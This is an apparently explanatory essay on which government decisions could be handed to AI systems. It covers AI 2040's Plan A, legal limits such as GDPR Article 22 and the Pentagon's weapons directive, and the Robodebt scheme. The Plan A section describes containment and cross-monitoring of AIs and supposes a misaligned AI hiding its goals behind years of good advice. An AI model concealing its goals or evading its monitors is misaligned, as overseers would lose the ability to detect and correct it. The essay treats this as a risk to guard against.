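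**The pause.** In the mid-2030s, the two governments stop raising the limit on AI capabilities once AIs roughly match the best human experts. Alexander says safety at this stage depends mainly on containment. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries watch each model's actions and report anything suspicious to people, who also read the model's written reasoning. Nobody expects these measures to contain a superintelligence, so the pause has to come before one is built.

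In the scenario, voters, politicians and journalists consult AI forecasters about what different policies would do. According to Alexander, the hope behind it is that trustworthy systems could show convincingly which policies would succeed and which would end in disaster, giving governments the will to act. People still vote and pass laws, but advisers this persuasive would have enormous influence over both.

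Around 2040, once people are very certain that the AIs reliably have the intended goals, governments hand them what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes control of nuclear weapons. People keep the "policy layer", so the American president and China's leader still make day-to-day decisions. If someone attempted a coup and ordered a nuclear launch for no reason, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse.

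Before 2040, Plan A keeps AI in an advisory role only in government. Delegation comes much earlier in the economy, and by 2036–37 only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, according to 80,000 Hours' interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026). Kokotajlo warns that people who lose their jobs also lose political power, since governments have less reason to care about citizens whose work they do not need. Plan A pays everyone a share of the new wealth, but this income does not replace the bargaining power workers have from being able to strike.

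The AI Futures Project wants an exit because it does not expect the agreement to last. Alexander's examples include New START, a treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, which Russia suspended in 2023 and which expired in 2026. A secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips might also produce a dangerous AI after a decade or more, and cheaper hardware would eventually make such projects easier to hide. After the transfer, AIs could prevent people from starting a war or breaking the agreement, and there would be less need to hurry. Alexander would accept waiting until 2100 for superintelligence if the AIs said they needed that long to make it safe.

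### What the AIs would have to show

The scenario's fullest set of conditions for trusting AIs with this kind of authority is in its alignment supplement, which *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* quotes and reorganises. The supplement, a self-described "very rough draft", was written for Plan C, a more dangerous situation in which one responsible company leads its competitors by between one and twelve months. The company hands the AIs responsibility for developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions, but not for running a government, so the conditions are at best a guide to what Plan A would require.

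The AIs must be able to automate AI research and continuing work on safety. They must also do well at tasks whose results people cannot easily check, such as deciding how to gain more time before competitors catch up. The company should still have some of its lead, so that the AIs do not have to rush as soon as they take over the work.

The most demanding condition is that the AIs be in what the roadmap calls a "Basin of Good Deference", which means they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so. Mistakes should then shrink with each generation. If the first AIs do not meet this condition, an early fault could persist or grow, and people would have given up the job of correcting it.

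The roadmap also argues for handing over control deliberately. It predicts that companies will increase capabilities too quickly while trying for too long to keep people in the loop. Eventually people would become too slow to follow events, and control would pass to the AIs without anyone deciding they were ready. Measuring readiness and choosing a date for the handover would be safer than letting it happen unnoticed.

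A good record as an adviser would not meet these conditions. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a capable AI with the wrong goals might realise that they were wrong and hide them until it no longer needed to. Its advice could be excellent for years, just like a trustworthy system's. Plan A therefore puts more weight on studying how the models work internally, on having independently trained AIs monitor one another and, if possible, on new kinds of AI whose behaviour researchers can prove things about.

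Even with better evidence, governments would face a difficult choice about whether to keep the ability to take the powers back. If a president can cancel the AI's control over nuclear weapons, so can a president who is planning a coup. But a mistake about the AI's goals may be permanent if nobody can cancel its control. Letting a tax office's model settle small refunds is very different, because the office can stop it the next morning.

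### Objections to the transfer

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who helped critique drafts of the plan, would prefer a slower handover. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz agrees and says the scenario's authors would too. Part of the disagreement is about how to read the date. Ngo says the scenario makes it hard to tell which events are goals and which are there for realism. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, responded by pointing to a supplement that separates the two.

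Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) makes a deeper objection. He expects people who work with AIs on alignment to reach wrong answers. He thinks the honest conclusion would probably be that nothing like current methods can produce a safe superintelligence, but that people would be unlikely to accept this and stop. He still sees some value in trying Plan A, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to halt development completely, which the scenario calls Plan S.

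Kokotajlo replies that the pause can continue indefinitely if researchers have not solved alignment. This is an important safeguard because it means 2040 is not a deadline, but it conflicts with the group's main reason for rejecting Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario's prediction that even a well-run Plan S might plausibly collapse within about a decade and start another race. The group considers Plan A more stable, partly because it lets countries share the benefits of progress. Even so, if alignment took 30 years, Plan A would need a treaty to last that long.

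Another objection is that the pause could not hold. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that millions of AIs near the level of top human experts would produce superintelligence long before 2040. This concern is serious because, on the scenario's default path without an agreement, AIs go from about the level of the planned pause to superintelligence in only two months. Plan A relies on inspections and limits on research to stretch those two months into several years.

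The plan's supporters acknowledge that it is risky. According to 80,000 Hours, its authors put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo estimates a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. He defends it as better than the alternatives. That argument has little force for people who do not expect superintelligence soon, because to them the plan's restrictions would be burdensome and the danger remote.

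### A cabinet adviser and a virtual minister

Governments have already given AI systems official titles. In June 2025 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the cabinet from January 2026. It would also advise the boards of federal bodies and government-owned companies. The system would analyse decisions immediately and provide technical advice.

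Ministers kept the power to decide, so the appointment fits the advisory model. But the announcement included no commitment to publish the system's advice or the cabinet's reasons for accepting or rejecting it. Without a public record, people outside the government cannot judge whether the advice is good or whether ministers ever disagree with it. The cabinet could keep a private record, but the public would have to trust its account of the results.

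Albania's AI system, Diella, began in 2025 as a virtual assistant that helped people obtain documents on a government website. In September of that year, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a minister for public procurement. He said that decisions on government contracts would move step by step from the ministries to Diella, and that this would make tenders free of corruption. This was a plan to delegate decisions, although the government gave no details at the announcement of how people would oversee the system.

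Opposition politicians called the appointment unconstitutional. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, Diella, so a person remained accountable for its actions. Diella's title is therefore a poor guide to its powers, which depend on whether an official can reject its assessment of a bid and whether a contract can go ahead without an official's signature.

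In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors investigating alleged tender rigging at the state agency that developed Diella had senior officials there placed under house arrest. The allegations concerned the officials' conduct, not Diella's assessments, but they expose a gap in Rama's argument, because software that cannot take a bribe still depends on the people who choose its data, write its scoring rules and control its updates.

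## Decisions that should never be delegated

Plan A would eventually hand nuclear weapons to AIs, and Albania planned to hand over its public contracts. Both plans assume that a system may hold power if it uses that power well enough. Many people reject this for at least some decisions. They think no program should send someone to prison in a judge's place, even if the program would make fewer mistakes.

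The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued in the 1970s that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. That argument weakens if later machines show something like both. More recent arguments depend less on what machines lack and more on who has the right to decide and who must answer for the result.

### The Non-Delegable Core

The clearest modern statement comes from Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*. They set out ten principles for governing digital systems and for governing with their help. The tenth is the "Non-Delegable Core", a class of government decisions that no algorithm may make, however capable it is. A decision falls in the core if it involves any of the following:

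- fundamental rights
- coercive power
- irreversible consequences
- moral judgement about circumstances that nobody can fully specify in advance

Decisions that should never be delegated include bail decisions, welfare determinations and child protection referrals. A person must take part in making each one. Supervising from a distance or reviewing the result afterwards is not enough, which rules out relying on a human on the loop. A human in the loop is enough only if that person has the authority and the ability to disagree with the machine.

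In a democracy, authority runs from voters through parliament and ministers to officials, and Engin and colleagues hold that a decision is legitimate only if this chain ends with a person who can bear responsibility for it. Engineers can log an AI system's outputs and inspect its logic, but nobody can punish the system or remove it from office as they could a minister. Engin and colleagues leave open whether people judge better than machines.

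The better a system seems to perform, the harder it is for an official to justify overruling it. Officials then defer to the system, which in effect delegates the decision to it. This can happen even when the system is poor. The officials who ran Australia's unlawful Robodebt scheme gradually removed human review of its debt notices, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

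Engin and colleagues argue that core decisions are those that rules written in advance cannot settle. This is their reply to the common objection that any decision a machine makes under rules written by people is already a human decision. The reply is convincing for a child protection case with unusual family circumstances, but less so for a welfare payment calculated from income and household size by a fixed formula, even though welfare determinations are among their examples.

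They also reject using a second AI to check the first, because this lengthens the chain of authority without reaching a person. The AIs that monitor one another in Plan A might make the plan safer, but they would not make it legitimate by this standard.

The objection they take most seriously is that a well-designed algorithm can be more consistent than a human bureaucracy, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept this and agree that a state fails the public by refusing to use a system that would help. But they argue that these gains improve the decision without making anyone answerable for it. A claimant who mainly wants the right amount of money on time may think that is a poor reason to keep a slower, less accurate official.

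Some decisions matter only in bulk. When a social media company removes one post, the effect is usually small, but removing millions can change what a country is able to discuss. The principle requires that an institution with the power to correct such patterns monitor them continuously, but a person does not have to make each decision.

Engin and colleagues leave the exact boundary in areas such as immigration and criminal justice to later work. This is a serious gap, because "coercive power" could cover everything from a life sentence to a parking fine.

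### What the grounds for a ban require

Several arguments support keeping the core decisions with people, but not all of them lead to a ban on delegation. Some require only that a person can review the decision or hear an appeal.

The most general argument against delegating certain decisions is based on the consent of the governed. Officials get their power from the people they govern, so a machine's power must come from the people too. An elected parliament could meet this requirement by passing a law that lets software settle tax refunds, publishing the rules, and repealing the law if voters dislike the results. Consent requires authorisation and a real chance to withdraw it. It therefore rules out delegation only when later voters could not take the power back, because they would be living under an arrangement they never had a chance to refuse.

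Scotland and Wales run their own health services, while the UK Parliament controls the rules on data protection and medical devices. Engin and colleagues argue that the government responsible for each service must authorise any AI system used in it, even if another level of government built the system.

Accountability requires a responsible person or institution, but it does not require a person to decide each case. Institutions often answer for acts that no senior person approved. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. Ministers also answer to parliament for decisions by officials they have never met.

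Finding that person can be difficult. Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical standards can show that an agent had permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether that person had the authority to let it act. Supporters of a ban can also argue that a minister's officials are themselves accountable and can refuse an unlawful order. If software replaces them, the minister may be the only person left to blame for thousands of decisions that nobody examined.

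Respect for the person affected is a reason to keep some decisions with humans, apart from concerns about accuracy or blame. Someone who faces prison can speak to a judge who understands what losing ten years of freedom means. The case for a ban based on respect is strongest for criminal punishment, because a sentence also expresses the community's condemnation, and a program probably cannot condemn anyone on the community's behalf. Automatically approving a student's grant within a minute shows the student no such disrespect. For most decisions between these extremes, a hearing with a person who can change the result seems sufficient. Requiring only an official's signature would not ensure respect, because the official could sign a refusal without reading the file.

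An appeal cannot undo some harms. A tax office can repay money with interest, but a court cannot help a refugee who has been killed after deportation. When a decision could cause irreversible harm, either a person must make it or the action must wait until any appeal is over. But because the aim is to prevent harm, the same argument would favour a machine that made fewer irreversible mistakes than people. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, as when a missile is seconds from a ship. A ban on delegation that applies no matter how accurate machines become must therefore rest on the other grounds.

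### What administrative law adds

Legislatures have long given power to bodies that know more than they do and may have different aims. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws on American administrative law for guidance on letting AI systems help govern AI. Congress cannot test every chemical, so it creates an agency with expert staff. It then has trouble judging the agency's work, and the agency may come to serve its own interests or those of the industry it regulates. A government that relies on a very capable AI faces both problems.

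American law allows delegation to agencies on several conditions:

- Congress must provide an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, so it cannot simply hand over power.
- On questions of major importance, Congress must state the delegation very clearly.
- The agency must consider the evidence and give its true reasons. It cannot invent a justification afterwards.
- Before making a rule, it generally has to publish a proposal and let the public comment.

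Courts can enforce the duty to give reasons without being experts, through "hard look" review. In 1983 the Supreme Court rejected the road-safety agency's decision to drop a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had not explained why it did not require airbags alone. The justices could see that this explanation was missing without deciding how well airbags worked.

In 2024 the Supreme Court also ruled that courts should no longer defer to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. Caputo describes the concern as too much autonomy with too little oversight. By analogy, an AI should not resolve doubts about the limits of its own powers.

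Caputo applies these ideas to the point at which a new model needs a full safety evaluation. An AI could research the question and propose a threshold under clear instructions, while an accountable person might still accept or reject it. An AI could also decide how to divide a company's safety testers among different risks, provided it gave reasons and a person approved any very large change. Caputo suggests that critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI might need closer human control. Even for these, he would consider letting AIs do the design work under significant human instruction and oversight, so his framework is more permissive than the Non-Delegable Core.

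Caputo acknowledges that administrative law does not fit many of AI's problems, but he does not work through the differences. The comparison is probably weakest on the duty to give reasons, because an AI's written reasons are, for now, weaker evidence of how it reached a decision than an agency's are. A court can compare an agency's official explanation with its records, and staff can testify or leak documents. A language model can write a fluent explanation that does not describe how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes that research on models' internal workings will one day reveal more about an AI's reasons than anyone can learn about an official's.

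Scale is another difference. An agency may spend a year consulting on a rule that lasts for decades, while an AI could make ten thousand decisions a day. Public comment can still improve the rules the AI follows, but the agency can't consult on each decision. If every office uses the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once, whereas a hundred officials are likely to make different ones.

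### Legal lines between advice and decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, comes closest to a general ban. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It binds public bodies as well as companies, but a separate law covers police work on crime.

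Article 22's prohibition has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 therefore often provides a right of review instead of prohibiting the decision. It has applied since May 2018, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed new wording that would let organisations use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

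The word "solely" seems to leave a loophole, since an organisation could have an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in December 2023 in its SCHUFA judgment (case C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts. After a lender refused a loan, the applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

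The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have had to ask for an explanation from a bank that did not know how the score worked.

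The judgment interprets Article 22 for courts throughout the EU and remains the leading authority on this point. It sets no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. A welfare office that buys fraud scores and almost always follows them has good reason to worry that its reliance counts as strong, even if an official signs each letter.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead sets design rules. Companies that supply "high-risk" systems, including many for hiring, public benefits and law enforcement, must build them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. They do not usually have to approve each result, so a human on the loop can satisfy Article 14. But when a system identifies people remotely from features such as their faces, two competent people must separately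 confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

The Act is in force, but most organisations do not yet have to follow Article 14. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 in listed areas such as employment and to 2 August 2028 in regulated products. The Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

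American federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Under the memorandum, an AI use is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. As in the SCHUFA judgment, the test is the output's influence on the decision, so a use can be high-impact even when a person makes the final decision.

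Agencies must test such systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people must also be able to get a human review and appeal. Unless they have a waiver, agencies must stop any high-impact use that does not meet the minimum requirements. The memorandum allows delegation under these conditions. It binds agencies but gives citizens no new right to sue.

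M-25-21 does not apply to national security systems. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) treated M-25-21 as current guidance. It also ordered officials to write a separate policy for national security systems within 90 days. That policy should be as consistent with the civilian rules as possible, "to the extent appropriate".

### Rules for autonomous weapons

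Killing someone is both coercive and irreversible, so it falls within the Non-Delegable Core. American policy is looser. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

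A person does not have to approve each target. For example, a ship's commander might activate a defensive system that then selects which incoming missiles to shoot down. The commander judges when and where to use it, and against what kind of threat. The weapon must keep to the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt the operator for more input.

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before use in the field. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this review if there is an urgent military need. The review is not required for weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected, or for some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects such as missiles.

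The directive binds the whole department, including the armed forces, but not the CIA or foreign militaries. It does not cover cyber weapons or mines. As Breaking Defense reported when the 2023 version appeared, it does not ban any particular weapon system.

Critics find the main requirement too vague. Human Rights Watch (2023) argues that the department missed a chance to clarify the phrase about human judgement, which it kept from the 2012 version. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes a government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term because no single level of judgement suits every situation. That flexibility makes sense for weapons as different as a missile shield and an attack drone, but it also makes violations hard to identify.

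The 2023 directive was still in force in June 2026, when NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September. The order also requires annual reviews, so the updated rule may not last long. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updated definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

Congress may make the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" harder to change by writing it into law. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee backed a draft defence act for 2027 that would do this, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The act was not yet final when the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* described plans for a new military command for autonomous systems that autumn.

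Military doctrine is moving towards more delegation. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new targeting guidance that foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The guidance suggests that faster warfare may require fully autonomous systems, but warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Anthropic, which supplies AI to the Pentagon, has clashed with it because the company insists that people make the final decision to use force.

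### Rules for nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not define human control or provide for inspections or penalties. It is not legally binding, and Biden has since left office, so its effect depends on whether the present governments honour it.

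Section 1638 of the US defence act for the 2025 fiscal year makes it American policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. As a statement of policy, the section guides the executive branch but contains no penalty, and it does not bind other countries. It remains in force until Congress changes it.

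Plan A's transfer of nuclear control to AIs would contradict both commitments, but neither commitment sets a specific limit on using AI to detect an attack or prepare the president's options. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged the report a false alarm. A leader with full control over the launch decision could still order a launch because of a false warning if nobody in Petrov's position had the time or confidence to question it.

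## Delegating wherever AI decides better

Petrov's one good decision is weak evidence of how officials perform on ordinary days. Officials get tired, forget things, favour evidence that fits what they already believe, and treat similar people differently. Someone who wants to delegate more can accept that AI systems make mistakes and still ask whether they make fewer than the people who now do the job. If they do, an agency that keeps the less accurate officials is choosing to make more mistakes, each of which affects someone.

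The legal scholars Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, think the weaknesses of human judgement are almost enough to make the case for government AI. One of their examples is the 1986 Challenger disaster, when managers launched the space shuttle in cold weather while key people were tired and under pressure from colleagues. Coglianese and Lai don't claim that AI would have prevented it, but they doubt that adding more people to a decision fixes the problem, because groups tend to exaggerate a bias that their members share, and the wish to agree discourages dissent.

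They also cite estimates of what algorithms could achieve. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in a 2018 study of bail that an algorithm could have cut the number of people in jail by up to 42% with no increase in crime. Researchers in another study estimated that algorithms could have helped inspectors find up to 600% more violators of water pollution rules. Both figures are projections from past data, not results from a system that an agency used.

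### How much the judge matters

Asylum decisions in the United States can depend heavily on which judge hears the case. In a 2008 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined immigration judges' decisions. Some judges may hear stronger cases than others, so GAO adjusted for differences such as the applicant's nationality and whether they had a lawyer. After this adjustment, in 14 of 19 courts, people who had applied on their own initiative were still at least four times as likely to get asylum from the most generous judge as from the strictest judge in the same court.

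*Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned*, an analysis of court records by the research group TRAC, also found that unadjusted refusal rates among the 17 judges in San Francisco ranged from 15.3% to 97.7% of applicants.

When two judges would decide the same case differently, at least one is wrong, but their disagreement doesn't show which. Software that applied a single rule to every case would remove the disagreement but could still refuse people who face death if deported. The government rarely learns what happens to people it deports, so it has no good record of correct decisions to train a model on. A model trained on past decisions would learn something like the judges' average. Outcomes would no longer depend on which judge an applicant was assigned, but nobody would know whether the average was right. Clearer guidance or a second hearing in unusual cases might also reduce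 disagreement while leaving the decisions to judges.

### Coglianese and Lai's tests

Coglianese and Lai do not want agencies to automate everything they can. They set four preconditions, and an agency should leave a task with people if it cannot meet each of them at least roughly:

- **Resources.** The agency needs the money, expertise, computing power and security to build, test, maintain and oversee the system.
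- **A precise goal.** A machine-learning algorithm needs an objective in mathematical form. "Fairness" is too vague. The agency would have to define it, perhaps as approving applicants from each group in proportion to their share of applications, and decide how much accuracy it would give up to achieve this.
- **Enough data.** There must be many similar past cases, in digital records that the agency can link together.
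- **External validity.** The data must fit the people and conditions the system will meet. A model that learned to forecast employment in stable years may fail in a pandemic.

The agency then compares the system's current performance with its own. It should look at accuracy, speed, cost and consistency, at how the system treats the people who use it, and at wider effects on society. The system does not have to be perfect, since even a mediocre chatbot may be better than waiting on the telephone for hours. But the harm an error does matters as much as the number of errors. A postal service might accept a few more missorted letters in return for a large saving, but a regulator looking for safety risks on oil rigs should not accept more errors to save money.

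Coglianese and Lai also tell agencies to expect public and legal controversy. The risk grows with the stakes and with how far the system replaces human decisions. A chatbot that resets staff passwords can work unsupervised without controversy, while a system that only advises on valuable business licences may be challenged in court. For high-stakes systems, they recommend involving the public in the design, publishing the test results and considering an outside review. The agency could also run the system alongside its staff for a while and compare the two. After the switch, it should keep checking the system so that it can find problems while it still has the experienced staff it would need to switch back.

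Coglianese and Lai find no general obstacle to any of this in American law. Courts decide how much procedure a person is due by weighing the person's interests, the risk of error and the cost to the government. A system that makes fewer errors at lower cost should do well on that test, and they suggest that the law might one day require agencies to use one. Their position is close to the opposite of the Non-Delegable Core, which keeps bail decisions with people however accurate an AI system is.

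### When there is no time to ask

The comparison between AI and human officials changes when the official would decide too late. Suppose a ship detects four missiles 15 kilometres away, each approaching at 300 metres a second, so that they will arrive in 50 seconds. If an operator needs 20 seconds to confirm each target, two of the missiles will hit before the operator can confirm them, even if the ship's weapons destroy each confirmed target instantly. An automatic system does not have to judge as well as a trained officer here, because the ship would otherwise have no defence against those two missiles.

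Network defence has the same problem on a longer timescale. An intruder copying 100 megabytes a second would get 360 gigabytes in the hour it might take to wake a duty officer and explain the alarm, while wrongly suspending one account does little harm.

Speed is a weaker reason to delegate when a wrong response does serious damage. In March 2003 the crew of an American Patriot missile battery near the Iraqi border shot down a British Tornado jet, mistaking it for an incoming missile, and killed both people aboard. The crew made the decision to fire, but they had very little time to question what the system showed them. An attacker can also exploit an automatic response. If a ministry's software disconnects the building whenever it detects certain signs, an attacker can take the ministry offline just by producing those signs.

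The argument for letting AI act without waiting for approval is strongest when the action is urgent and either easy to reverse or limited to a narrow set of targets. For other actions, whether to wait depends on how often the reviewer would catch a mistake and how much harm the delay would do.

### The argument from rivalry

A government may also speed up its use of AI because it fears that a rival will get ahead. The US Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, bases its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* of 9 January on this fear. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins" and tells senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how closely a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

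Hegseth turns this into specific orders. The department must be able to deploy the newest models within 30 days of their public release, and its main AI projects must report monthly on how quickly they are deploying systems. A "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute, and Hegseth includes testing and certification policies among the possible barriers. One project will develop agents to support decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it).

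*Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano's commentary for the National Defense University, interprets the department's push for AI as a change in who holds decision-making authority. Much of the strategy is more modest. Giving AI models to three million military and civilian staff, for example, can leave every decision with a person. But the power to waive requirements could matter a great deal for weapons, because the rule on "appropriate levels of human judgment" was departmental policy, not a statute, when Hegseth wrote.

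Hegseth's argument differs from Coglianese and Lai's because he does not claim that AI makes better decisions than officers. He also does not estimate either of the risks he compares. The argument could still be right, since a military that is much slower than its opponent may lose however careful it is. Its weakness is that the opponent can reason the same way. If each side cuts its testing because the other might, both end up with less reliable weapons and neither gains a lead.

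The 30-day target also makes Coglianese and Lai's tests harder to pass. A tax office's clean record on 3,000 refunds is evidence about one model. If the office replaces that model the following month, much of the evidence no longer applies, and the office has to check again.

### Decisions that nobody can score

"Delegate wherever AI decides better" is a usable rule only if someone can find out which decisions were better. This is easy for small tax refunds, because there are thousands of cases and an inspector can establish the right amount in each.

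Bail decisions are harder to evaluate because a court sees how defendants behave only if it releases them, so nobody knows whether those it jailed would have committed crimes. Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by comparing judges. Lenient judges release some people whom strict judges would have jailed, so researchers can check whether the algorithm would have picked out the ones who went on to commit crimes. The result still depends on which outcomes the researchers count. A judge may also care about keeping a parent with their children, for example, and a measure based only on crime would leave that out.

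The hard part of setting a national budget is choosing the goal. Suppose a government can afford either a hospital programme that adds 500 years of healthy life or a railway that saves passengers 20 million hours. Even if an AI model predicted both numbers exactly, the railway would be the better choice only if one year of healthy life is worth less than 40,000 hours of travel time, and no amount of data can establish whether it is. Voters disagree about such questions and settle them partly through elections.

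Choosing war aims presents the same problem, with fewer cases to learn from. A government at war might want to recover all its territory, or to end the fighting quickly and accept a loss. Historians can argue afterwards about whether it achieved its aim, but that does not settle whether the aim was right. A model's accuracy in forecasting battles therefore does not show that it can choose war aims well.

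Decisions like these don't meet Coglianese and Lai's own conditions, since the goal is not precise and there are too few comparable cases. They want agencies to have enough statutory direction and public input before fixing any trade-off between values. They also argue that delegating to an algorithm can make government more accountable, because someone must first write down the exact objective.

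That argument fits the systems they had in mind, which learn to optimise an objective people have specified, but it fits language models much less well. An official can ask a language model for a "fair" budget without defining fairness, and it will produce one. The budget still contains trade-offs between hospitals and railways, but neither parliament nor the official chose them, and they may not appear in the text.

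A supporter of delegation can respond by splitting the decision. Parliament could decide how much a year of life is worth relative to an hour of travel, and an AI could then find the spending plan that achieves the most on those terms. Analysts could also score the forecasts that a large decision relies on, such as how far a sanction will reduce a country's exports. This division of work is sensible and keeps the contested choice with people. It is difficult in practice because politicians often avoid stating such trade-offs openly, and a budget involves hundreds of them.

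### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows that automating even a task with a correct answer can go wrong. The government approved it in 2015 to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26, the number of fortnights in a year. If the result was higher than the income the person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the department asked them to prove that they had not earned the difference. The department demanded repayment from anyone who could not.

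Suppose a woman works for half the year, earning A$26,000, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half.

| Period | Actual income per fortnight | Income the software assumed |
|---|---|---|
| 13 fortnights in work | A$2,000 | A$1,000 |
| 13 fortnights on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |

She correctly reported no earnings while on benefits, but the software calculated that she had failed to report A$1,000 every fortnight. The law based her entitlement on what she earned in each fortnight, so a debt calculated this way had no legal basis. Some checks went back to the 2010–11 tax year, and few people keep payslips that long.

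*Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra* (2023) records Prime Minister Anthony Albanese reading out the royal commission's estimates on the day it reported. The scheme cost the government about A$971 million, including the cost of winding it back, and saved about A$406 million, for a net loss of about A$565 million. Albanese said it had raised A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts against about 526,000 people. The government later cancelled or refunded debts, but refunds could not repair all the harm. The commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and had died by suicide.

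Defenders of automation can reply that Robodebt failed their own tests. Coglianese and Lai do not discuss the scheme, which used simple arithmetic and no machine learning, but their conditions still apply to it. The department lacked the fortnightly income data it needed, and an annual average was a poor substitute because many of the people affected had irregular work. The scheme also failed the comparison with existing practice. In 2014, the department's own analysis showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated manually, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Some of those differences may have been small, but the result should have stopped the project until someone explained it.

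The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) did not recommend banning automated decisions either. It recommended a consistent legal framework for them, a clear route to review, and a body with the power to audit the systems. It also recommended that the government let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms.

Uniform errors spread much further than one official's mistakes, but they are easier to correct. Because every case used the same faulty method, the government could identify the affected debts and cancel them together. If a thousand officials had each made their own mistakes, someone would have had to reopen every file.

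The reply is convincing about the software but less so about the institution. Before the scheme began, the department had the 95% figure, and government lawyers had advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be lawful. It went ahead because ministers wanted savings. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official intentionally misled another department while the proposal was on its way to cabinet, and that in 2017 a second intentionally misled the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. The Ombudsman concluded that April that the scheme complied with the law, and the scheme continued until after the government's Solicitor-General advised otherwise in September 2019. Coglianese and Lai's tests would have stopped Robodebt only if the people applying them had been willing to accept a result that cost the government money.

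## How the criteria sort particular functions

A test is harder to ignore if the people who must apply it agreed to it before they knew which answer would save money. Agreement on a test is possible because people who disagree about delegation still look at much the same features of a task. Eight features come up repeatedly:

- how clear the goal is, since a payment formula leaves less open than "a fair budget"
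- whether someone can check the output, and how much work that takes
- how much harm an error does
- whether the institution can undo the effects, and not only withdraw the order
- how long the decision can wait before the delay itself does harm
- how well the system has performed on this very task, as opposed to benchmarks or similar work
- whether many copies of the system could make the same mistake at once
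- whether the decision needs a person who can answer for it
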